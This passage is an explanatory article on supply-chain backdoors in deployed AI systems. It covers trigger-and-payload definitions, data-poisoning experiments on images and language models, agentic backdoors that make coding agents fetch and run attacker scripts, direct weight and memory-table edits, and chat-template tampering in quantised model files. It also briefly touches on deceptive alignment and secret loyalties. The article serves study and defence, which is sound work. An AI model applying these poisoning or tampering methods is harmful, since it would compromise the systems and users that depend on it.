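# Supply-chain backdoors and hidden behaviour as security risks in deployed AI systems

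## What is a backdoor in an AI system, and how does it differ from other faults?

A backdoor in an AI system is behaviour that someone has deliberately planted and that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs. For example, a company's programmers might use an AI coding agent with command-line access. For months the agent fixes tests and updates packages as they ask. Then a build fails with one particular error message, and the agent, while repairing the build, also sends the company's database password to an outside server. The condition that activates a backdoor is called its trigger (here, the error message), and the behaviour it activates is called its payload (here, the leak).

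This case is fictional. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a similar one, which he labels an illustration, not a reported incident. In it, an agent behaves normally for months until a routine-looking email triggers a dormant rule. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on AI backdoors, wrote that hidden triggers were not yet appearing outside the laboratory, but warned against taking this as a guarantee of safety.

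### What goes into a deployed system

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what it does. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running text through the model, measuring how far its predictions miss, and adjusting the weights slightly. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a bank's own support conversations. A reviewer can't read a model's weights the way they can read the source code of an ordinary program.

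A model alone only turns input into output. An agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a shell, a browser or email. Chu (2026) adds in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that an agent keeps information from one turn to the next and plans sequences of actions towards a goal. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory, tools, credentials and permissions, and carries out the actions the model proposes.

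The AI supply chain is everything that goes into such a system and everyone who supplies it. For the coding agent, it starts with text and code written by millions of strangers on the open web. Reese and colleagues point out that no single organisation can realistically vet all of it. A model developer then selects the data, runs the training and decides what testing to do before release. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosting platform distributes the files, and other people fine-tune the models, merge them with others or compress them to run on cheaper machines. The company may well end up with a derivative made by someone it knows only by an account name.

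The code comes from other sources. Volunteers and firms maintain the packages that load the weights, a vendor writes the harness, and third parties offer plugins for it. The company's own staff decide which credentials the agent holds, and cloud providers and chip makers supply the machines. Once the agent is running, anyone who can send it an email or edit a web page it visits controls part of what the model reads.

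A backdoor can enter at many of these points. Matsuoka says the original developer has the broadest opportunity to insert one, because it controls training, evaluation and provenance (a verifiable record of where a component came from and what people did to it). Matsuoka also lists fine-tuners, plugin maintainers, compromised download services and outsiders who tamper with data as possible sources.

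### A rule with a condition

Reese and colleagues, who call backdoors "trojans", define one as something in a neural network that makes it behave in a specific way when a specific trigger appears. Matsuoka extends the idea from the network to the whole deployed system and writes it as a conditional policy, a policy being a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. In compact form, with $s$ standing for the situation the system faces, the policy is:

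$$
p_{\theta}(a \mid s) = T(s)\, p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\, p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s), \qquad s = (x, e, m, h)
$$

The left side is the probability that the system produces $a$, an output or an action such as a shell command, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The situation $s$ has four parts: $x$ is the current conversation, such as a request to repair the build; $e$ is the state of the environment, such as retrieved documents and tool output; $m$ is persistent memory or configuration; and $h$ is the state and rules of the harness. The trigger predicate $T$ is a yes-or-no test on those four parts. When $T$ equals 1, the second term drops out and the system follows the malicious policy $p_{\text{mal}}$. When it equals 0, the first term drops out and the system follows the benign policy $p_{\text{benign}}$. For the coding agent, $T$ equals 1 when the error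 message appears in $e$. If training put the backdoor into the weights, this test exists only as a pattern spread across them, and no line of code computes it.

An attacker wants high success when $T=1$, normal performance when $T=0$, and few accidental activations. Researchers measure success by the attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the payload occurs. Normal performance gets the system through acceptance testing, because a customer who tries it on ordinary tasks sees a good product. To avoid accidental activations, the attacker has reason to choose a rare trigger. If the trigger were a common error message, the payload would be exposed within days, but a very rare message might never come up unless the attacker can put it in front of the agent.

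Matsuoka lists several kinds of trigger besides odd strings of characters: combinations of ordinary topics, dates, the language or organisation in which the system works, text that a tool returns, the presence of a particular tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of conversation. $T$ takes four inputs, and a tester who types questions into a chat window varies only one of them, so good results from that test do not show that the same model is safe in a different harness.

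### Where the rule can sit

The formula does not require the malicious rule to be in $\theta$. An implant in the weights is copied along with the model, remains after a conversation is cleared, and may survive later fine-tuning. An attacker needs access to the weights or influence over training to put it there. The usual route in the research literature is poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples or stored records so that a system learns or retrieves what the attacker wants.

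The definition mentions stored records because an attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent's stored context without changing the model's weights. The backdoor might be a note in the agent's long-term memory, a record in the document database it searches, or a saved example of an earlier job. It lasts until someone purges the store, and agents that share a memory also share the backdoor. In the harness, the backdoor might be a line in the startup instructions, a plugin, a tool description or a changed approval rule. It can come back after every restart, and a common update channel can deliver it to many customers at once.

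Matsuoka calls an implant latent if it changes what the system will do in future while staying inactive under ordinary observation, and durable if clearing the current context does not remove it. Removing a durable implant depends on where it is stored. If a company replaces the model but keeps the memory, anything an attacker wrote into the memory remains. A backdoor can also be used by someone who had no part in planting it, since they may discover its trigger or obtain it later.

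### Two precedents in ordinary software

The problem is older than machine learning. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a backdoor he had put into a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary file a computer runs. Whenever this compiler processed the source code of the Unix login command, it produced a login program that also accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's own source code would have spotted the piece that did this, so he added a second piece, which activated when the compiler processed its own source code and put both pieces into the new binary. He could then delete both from the source code, and every new compiler would still carry the backdoor, even though a reviewer reading the source code would find no trace of it.

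Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The compiler was only his example, and he thought such tampering would be harder to find in lower-level programs, down to the hardware's microcode. AI models are worse in one respect, because their weights resemble Thompson's binary but never had a complete, readable source.

Thompson's backdoor was a demonstration, but the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 was a real attempt to compromise servers around the world. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems, and one volunteer had maintained it for years. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) traces the attacker's involvement from October 2021 to March 2024. Under the name "Jia Tan", the attacker contributed useful improvements, while other accounts, probably sock puppets, complained about slow releases until the maintainer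 handed over more of the work. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) divides the attack into five stages. By its dating, the attacker spent more than two years building trust and preparing the attack, then added the malicious files one day before their release on 24 February 2024.

The code reached OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines, through a chain of dependencies. It let the holder of one private key run commands without logging in, while everyone else got the ordinary login procedure. In the formula, $T$ equalled 1 only for connections made with that key, so it was almost impossible to activate the backdoor by accident.

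Freund (2024) found the xz backdoor because it slowed down logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he reported that logins on his test system were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that he had traced the delay to its source. When he gave his warning, the bad versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux attribute the discovery partly to luck, which seems fair, since it depended on noticing a half-second delay.

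Source review and signature checks, two common safeguards, did not help. Part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged releases, so people who read the public source repository could not have seen all of it. The releases also carried the genuine signature of a trusted maintainer, so, as *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) points out, a signature check at installation gave no grounds to reject them. Provenance records would have correctly shown that the package came from the person who was supposed to make it.

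### One leaked password, six explanations

At the fictional company, a security engineer finds a web request in the agent's log that sent the database password to an outside address. A backdoor or any of five other faults could have caused the request.

| Fault | How the password got out | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The error message activated a planted rule | Locate the implant, then replace the weights, rebuild the memory or reinstall the harness component |
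| Bug | A reporting routine attaches all settings to its crash reports, and its author forgot that the password is among them | Correct the routine |
| Exploitable vulnerability | An intruder used a programming flaw in the harness to make it send the request | Patch the flaw and trace what else the intruder did |
| Prompt injection | A web page told the agent to send the password, and the model complied | Keep untrusted text away from sessions that hold secrets, and restrict outgoing requests |
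| Malware in the model file | Ordinary program code in the file ran when the server loaded the model, and used the agent's tools | Delete the file, rebuild the server and replace its credentials |
| Misaligned goal | Training had rewarded passing builds above all else, and the model sent the password to an outside debugging service to get one | Change the training, and narrow the agent's permissions |

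In each case the company must change the password, but the other repairs depend on the correct diagnosis. For example, patching the harness does not remove a poisoned memory. Matsuoka makes the same point about a partly different set of cases, which also includes a hosted provider that keeps the data its customers send.

Intent separates a backdoor from a bug. Thompson wrote that his change to the compiler would have counted as a bug had it not been deliberate. But intent is hard to infer from code. In November 2021 the Jia Tan account replaced a function in another project with a less secure variant, and Lins and colleagues could not tell whether this was related to the later attack. The problem is worse in neural networks. Reese and colleagues found that a network that consistently gets one category wrong may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and such false alarms were a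 problem throughout their programme.

Unlike an exploitable vulnerability, which an attacker finds, a backdoor is a weakness that the attacker creates. In AI models, the closest counterpart to an exploitable vulnerability is the adversarial example, an input that someone crafts to make a trained, untampered network fail. Reese and colleagues note that backdoors and adversarial examples behave very similarly when observed from outside.

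In prompt injection, a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The malicious rule arrives with the text, whereas a backdoor's rule is already in place, so its trigger can be harmless in itself. An untampered agent that met the same error message would just repair the build. The distinction no longer holds if an agent saves injected text to its memory, because the text can then work as an implant in stored context.

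Malware in a model file runs when the file loads, whatever the weights contain. Matsuoka considers it easier for an attacker to make reliable and easier for standard security tools to catch. It is also the fault in this group known to occur in public model repositories, where, according to Reese and colleagues, people have found models that carry malicious code without any hidden trigger.

A misaligned goal is a tendency that a model acquired in training and that its designers did not want. Nobody planted it, and there may be no single payload to find. Chu also distinguishes threats that sit in weights or training data from those with no discrete payload. Two cases resemble both a backdoor and a misaligned goal. A secret loyalty is a model's concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, so someone who plants one has planted a goal. In deceptive alignment,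 a model with an unwanted goal of its own behaves well only while it is being tested, which would look from outside much like a backdoor, though nobody planted it.

### Two broader terms

Investigators often see odd behaviour before they know whether anybody intended it. The term "hidden adaptive behaviour" can be used in either case. It means behaviour that did not appear in testing and that depends on, or changes with, the conditions of use. Every working backdoor that testing misses is an example. So is a coding agent that starts skipping security checks after six months because its own accumulated notes describe them as slow.

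An unplanned protocol is a communication channel or convention between systems that their designers did not intend or document. An attacker may have planted it, or it may have arisen in use. For example, two agents that share a ticket system might come to treat a certain label as a sign to leave a job alone, although no person gave it that meaning.

Neither is a standard technical term. The usual reference for established vocabulary is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations from the US standards institute. Matsuoka also follows it where it applies.

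## How does poisoned training data plant a backdoor?

Training fits a model's weights to its examples, so anyone who supplies some of the examples has some influence over the weights. A poisoning attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the payload, and the developer's own training program then trains the model to produce the payload when the trigger appears. Someone who has the finished model file could edit the weights directly, but poisoning also works for an outsider without access to the file.

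### One bright pixel

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the first well-known demonstration in *BadNets* (2017). They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier and accepts the result only if it scores well on a private set of test images. The customer also fixes the network's layout, so a dishonest firm can't attach a second network that detects the trigger. It has to find weights that make one ordinary network both classify images accurately and detect the trigger.

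Gu and colleagues' simplest case used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image. They copied a random portion of the images, lit the pixel in each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and trained the network on the originals and the altered copies. They repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. A network trained on the clean images read 99.5% of ordinary digits correctly, and the backdoored networks' error rates on these digits were at most 0.17 percentage points higher. When the pixel was bright, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. The attack still succeeded when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set.

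Gu and colleagues then trained detectors for US traffic signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it carried a sticker the size of a Post-it note. They tried three stickers, and the detectors misread between 90% and 94% of the stop signs that carried one. Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor, so one of the three backdoors lowered accuracy by about three points. They also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

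The attacker in these experiments was a dishonest firm that ran the whole training process, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the training settings before the poisoning would work. An attacker who only posts text on the web can't control how a model is trained.

### Why normal accuracy hardly suffers

The measure of error that training tries to reduce is called the loss. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the loss on a partly poisoned training set as a weighted average:

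$$
L_{\varepsilon}(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\, L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)
$$

Again, $\theta$ is the weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of training examples that are poisoned. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on clean examples and $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the average loss on poisoned ones. In the digit experiment with 10% poison, the total loss is 0.9 times the average loss on ordinary digits plus 0.1 times the average loss on digits with the bright pixel, where the model is trained to give the attacker's answer.

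A network that reads the digit correctly whether or not the pixel is bright has a low first term but a high second term. Both terms can be low if the network's answer depends on the pixel, so reducing the combined loss favours this conditional rule. No clean example contradicts the rule, because no clean image has the bright pixel. If the trigger were common in clean data, the two terms would conflict, and the attacker would have to accept either a weaker backdoor or visible mistakes.

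Halder and colleagues also worked out how much a small dose of poison should harm performance on clean data. Suppose the clean loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum at the weights $\theta_0$. For small $\varepsilon$, they proved that

$$
\theta_{\varepsilon} - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g, \qquad
\Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H^{-1} G H^{-1} g
$$

where $\Delta$ is the added loss on clean test data. The vector $g$ is the slope of the poisoned loss minus the slope of the clean loss at $\theta_0$, and so gives the direction of the poison's pull. $H$ and $G$ describe how sharply the clean training loss and the clean test loss curve around that point. The weights move in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the damage grows only with its square, because the ground at the bottom of a valley is flat and a small sideways step hardly changes the height. Cutting the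 poison to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth.

Real language models did not follow this exactly. In the training runs that Halder and colleagues measured, the damage grew as a power of $\varepsilon$ that was not a whole number and that changed with model size and training time. Those runs also used more poison than a backdoor attacker would and did not include a test for a backdoor. The theorem gives a good reason to expect small doses to do little damage, but it can't predict how much damage they will do to a particular model.

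### 250 documents

A language model gets most of its training in a first phase called pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier research on poisoning this phase assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage.

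Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models.

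Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. To measure this, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

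The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. A given number of documents had nearly, but not exactly, the same effect across sizes. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that, with 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlapped.

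The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the share of poison in the largest successful 250-document run was

$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%
$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. The backdoor worked in both models, even though the poisoned share of their training data differed by a factor of more than 20.

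Gibberish is an unusual payload, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different one. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and planted a rule that made it switch from English to German after the trigger. They poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the percentage. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same training step. The researchers suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data before it learns the rule.

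### Why the count matters more than the share

This result looks odd beside the combined loss, where the poisoned term has weight $\varepsilon$ and should fade as the dataset grows. Part of the answer is visible if one writes $\varepsilon = n/N$, for $n$ poisoned documents among $N$, and multiplies the loss by $N$:

$$
N L_{\varepsilon}(\theta) = (N-n)\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + n\, L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)
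$$

Over one pass through the data, the total influence of the poisoned documents depends on $n$. Adding clean documents enlarges the other term, but those documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to teach the model a different response to it. This explanation is informal and not a proof. However, Souly and colleagues found that long further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor.

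To poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset, an attacker would have to place 260 million tokens in it, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. If 250 documents are enough, one person could write them. A larger dataset would also no longer protect the developer, because it would give the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents.

Developers also cannot rely on 250 poisoned examples as a minimum. Souly and colleagues generated their poison with a simple recipe, and *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that measured vulnerability rises strongly with the effort an attacker puts into selecting the examples.

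There are good reasons to doubt that the number applies to the systems people use today. The payload was harmless and easy to learn, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write unsafe code or bypass its safety rules. Thirteen billion weights is also far fewer than the leading models have. Souly and colleagues didn't show that their pretraining backdoors would outlast realistic safety training.

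### From gibberish to commands

Among these limits, later work has most directly addressed the harmless payload. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data for all the later training that turned the models into agents that operate a command line. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker could change the script at any time, a fixed rule in the weights would let them run whatever code they later chose.

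Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. They wrote the poison either as imitation chat transcripts, in which the assistant answered the trigger with the command, or as ordinary technical prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, which presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. The prose worked much better. In the largest model, with the more effective of two triggers, its success rate was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the transcripts. The researchers suggest that later training overwrites a learned pattern of reply but not a learned "fact".

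One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker putting it there. The table gives the results for the prose poison after all later training.

| Model size | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
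|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are more generous than an ordinary attack success rate because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared at least once. They reasonably argue that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, but a single encounter is less likely to produce the command than the table suggests. On prompts without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

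A bigger qualification is the amount of poison, since 0.1% of the text comes to about 500,000 documents at the length the researchers used. When they cut this to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, which they attributed to noise. They tried the smaller amounts only with the rare string, so the file-path trigger might do better. So far, a few hundred documents have been enough to make a model produce gibberish, but making it run a harmful command dependably has taken hundreds of thousands. Success rose with model size throughout, but every model read the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as datasets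 grow.

### Getting the documents in

All these experiments start with the poisoned documents already in the training set. Anthropic argues that getting them there was always the attacker's main difficulty, and that the exact number of documents matters less. For instance, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Poisoning some training datasets costs little. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned web images. The dataset lists web addresses instead of storing the images, so an attacker can change what is at an address after the compilers have looked at it. For text, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma,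 an open pretraining dataset. That is more than Hu and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, who found that poisoned content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines.

Developers filter the data they collect, which forces an attacker to plant more poisoned pages. If a filter removes 99% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to survive must plant 25,000. But a filter has to detect the pages, and the gibberish documents are much easier to detect than the technical prose that Hu and colleagues wrote. Searching the training text for the trigger may also fail. Bouaziz and colleagues, whose work both teams cite, planted a response to a trigger that never appeared in the training text.

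### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and often come from fewer hands. Souly and colleagues tested them too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. For every poisoned example they included a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal, which taught the model exactly where the rule applied. They then varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it made little difference. The formula they fitted to the results, with $n$ poisoned examples in a set of $N$, was

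$$
\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot N^{-0.86^{\,n}}
$$

With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives about 80% in a set of 1,000 and 76% in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is best read as a summary of their runs.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave more than 80% success in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. But in the smallest set, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). An outside attacker doesn't know the learning rate, so they would have to plant extra examples to be safe.

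*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that earlier attacks often succeeded with only tens of poisoned examples, and that the ratings people give to a model's answers can also be poisoned.

### Teaching an agent to misbehave

Fine-tuning can also attach a backdoor to an agent's actions. *BadAgent* (2024) reports success rates consistently above 85% for attacks on three agents doing three kinds of task, using no more than 500 poisoned examples. In the active version, an attacker with access to the agent types in the trigger. In the passive version, as *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the agent encounters the trigger in its environment while working. The passive version suits an attacker who can't access the agent directly but can edit something it will read.

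Developers often teach an agent by fine-tuning it on records of earlier tasks, including the commands it ran and the pages it opened. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) deals with poisoning in this part of the supply chain, and considers attackers who tamper with publicly shared datasets, with crowdsourced fine-tuning projects or with the pretrained model that a developer starts from. In the last case the developer's own records could be entirely clean. (An attacker can also poison the memory of an agent already in use, which requires no training.)

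A small backdoor attack can now cost less than $100. Digital Trends reported in 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, had backdoored an open-weight model for less than that in about an hour. She first fine-tuned a model to use different JavaScript conventions even when a user told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on the machine hosting it. The report gives no success rate, model name or comparison with an untampered model, so it is better evidence of the attack's cost than of its reliability. She also found larger models easier to compromise. Hu and colleagues saw the same trend, but Souly and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples during fine-tuning than the 8-billion-weight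 Llama, and they couldn't determine why.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by work on a particular project. The researcher trained a small add-on set of weights for each of five open-weight models. When he asked the altered models to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, all of their outputs contained the payload. They behaved normally on every other task he tested. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it may seem, because AISLE is a security company reporting its own test of a single trigger that the tester chose. Still, an ordinary request from a kernel programmer would have activated the backdoor.

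### A few examples or a small share?

Reports of these attacks tend to conflate the number of poisoned examples with their share of the training data. Experiments that give both figures show that one can be large while the other is small.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digit images | About 6,000 | 10% |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, 13 billion weights | 250 | 0.00016% |
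| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, main runs | About 500,000 | 0.1% |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning, set of 1,000 | 50 to 90 | 5% to 9% |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning, set of 100,000 | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 0.09% |

The number of poisoned examples determines how much work the attacker has to do, while their share of the training set affects how likely a developer is to find them by hand. Someone who reads 100 random examples from a set of 1,000 containing 50 poisoned ones will almost certainly find at least one, but in a set of 100,000 with the same 50, the chance is about 5%. The "no more than 500" poisoned examples in *BadAgent* would therefore take little work to make, but 500 would be half of a fine-tuning set of 1,000, and an outsider could not get that many past a developer who looked.

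*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most research assumes an outside attacker and so limits the poisoned share of the training data to 5% or less, whereas a malicious model builder can poison most or all of it. Paxton-Fear and the AISLE researcher were both in the builder's position. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger usually receives the weights without the training data, so it can't inspect that data.

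## Where else can an attacker tamper with an AI system before it is deployed?

An attacker who can write to a finished model file can change the model's weights directly, without access to the training data. Attackers can also alter something that ships with the model or runs beside it, such as the program that formats its conversations, a software package, an agent's instructions or a chip. Researchers have demonstrated the subtler attacks in laboratories, but confirmed attacks on real users have mostly relied on ordinary malicious code.

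### Editing the weights

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each containing thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from its inputs and weights. When that number is high, the neuron adds to the residual stream, the running set of values from which the model picks its next token. Some neurons are rarely active in ordinary use, so an attacker can rewrite them without changing anything a customer is likely to notice.

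Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, exploited these dormant neurons in an attack called Lazarus. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes how the attack selects dormant neurons, repurposes them to detect a trigger, and refines the edit through gradual adjustments like those used in ordinary training. The rest of the model needs no retraining. Papailiopoulos explains in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* that each reprogrammed neuron can force the model to produce one token, so a short chain of them can produce a complete command.

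In one test he changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and gave the resulting agent a faulty web server to repair. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server then refused a connection, the agent issued a command to download and run an external script. This closely resembles the fictional coding agent whose trigger was an error message. The paper reports that the method has a high success rate, preserves ordinary behaviour, needs few training samples and works with the command formats of different agents.

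Claude, Anthropic's model, worked out most of the method after Papailiopoulos asked it to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. TechRadar reports that Claude found the dormant neurons and improved the attack over several experiments. An attacker may therefore need less expertise than the technique suggests.

Attackers do need permission to change the stored weights. A compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). A company that trains its own model on carefully vetted data is therefore still exposed if an intruder reaches the place where the model is stored. Microsoft had not observed any attacker using Lazarus. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin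 Kirkwood, the security chief of Exabeam, accepted that firms should prepare for such attacks but thought the "sleeper agent" label went further than the evidence.

*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that also relied on small edits, changing either the stored representation of a single trigger word or a small group of weights in the middle of a network. The security company Synacktiv has also built a tool meant to plant a trigger in a mid-sized open-weight model with a small edit.

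### Editing a model's memory table

Fogel and colleagues' own attack concerns a newer component. Some recent models keep part of what they have learned in a large lookup table, which can sit in cheaper storage than the rest of the weights. At each token, the model uses the last few tokens as an address and retrieves the rows stored there. In Engram, a design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the main calculation is

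$$
k = W_k e, \qquad
\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h)^{\top}\operatorname{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad
v = \alpha\, W_o e
$$

$e$ is the combined content of the retrieved rows, and $h$ is the model's current internal state, of length $d$. $W_k$ and $W_o$ are tables of learned weights, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result $\alpha$ works as a gate, close to 1 when the retrieved rows match the current state and close to 0 when they don't. The table contributes the vector $v$, which the model adds to the residual stream after a further smoothing step.

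A phrase retrieves the same rows from the memory component regardless of the surrounding text, so the lookup already provides much of what an attacker needs to detect a trigger. The attacker only has to change what those rows contribute. Fogel and colleagues trained the memory component on matched pairs of inputs, one with the trigger and one without, and froze every other weight in the model.

The first experiment used a small model of 14.2 million weights that chose one of five tools. The backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered inputs and activated on 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 99.6%. Restoring the original memory values or closing the gate reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.32% or less, which rules out the possibility that it was stored somewhere else.

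They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-size open-weight model, by changing 0.019% of its weights. This time the payload switched off the model's refusal of harmful requests. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded on 47.8% of requests from HarmBench and 64.0% from AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it. The attack was much less reliable than in the small model.

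If a developer ships the memory table as a separate file, an attacker can replace that file without changing the main weights. A customer who verifies only the main weights would miss the change. Qwen stores the table and the weights in the same set of files, so checking the complete set against the original would reveal it.

### Adapters, merges and converted copies

Companies often run modified versions of the models that developers release. They may load an adapter, an add-on set of weights like the five that carried AISLE's Linux-kernel backdoor. They may use a merge, which combines the weights of several models and could include a backdoor from any contributor. Or they may use a quantised copy, which stores each number less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Anyone who performs one of these steps has the write access that Lazarus requires.

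Converting models to a quantised format is especially common. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face, the largest platform for open-weight models, held more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the usual format for quantised models, across about 180,000 repositories. Developers typically publish only the full-precision weights and leave the conversion to volunteers. Users treat a high download count as a sign that a copy is safe. Quantisation also changes nearly every weight slightly, so a customer can't confirm that a copy is clean by checking that it matches the original.

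### Chat templates

A GGUF file contains more than weights. It also holds a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the single marked-up text a model expects, with labels to show which part came from the user and which from the system's operator. The template runs every time the model answers. It can contain conditions, because it has to handle features such as tool use, and an attacker can add one more. If $C(m)$ is the text that the original template produces from a conversation $m$, the altered template produces

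$$
C'(m) =
\begin{cases}
\pi + C(m) & \text{if the trigger appears in the user's latest message} \\
C(m) & \text{otherwise}
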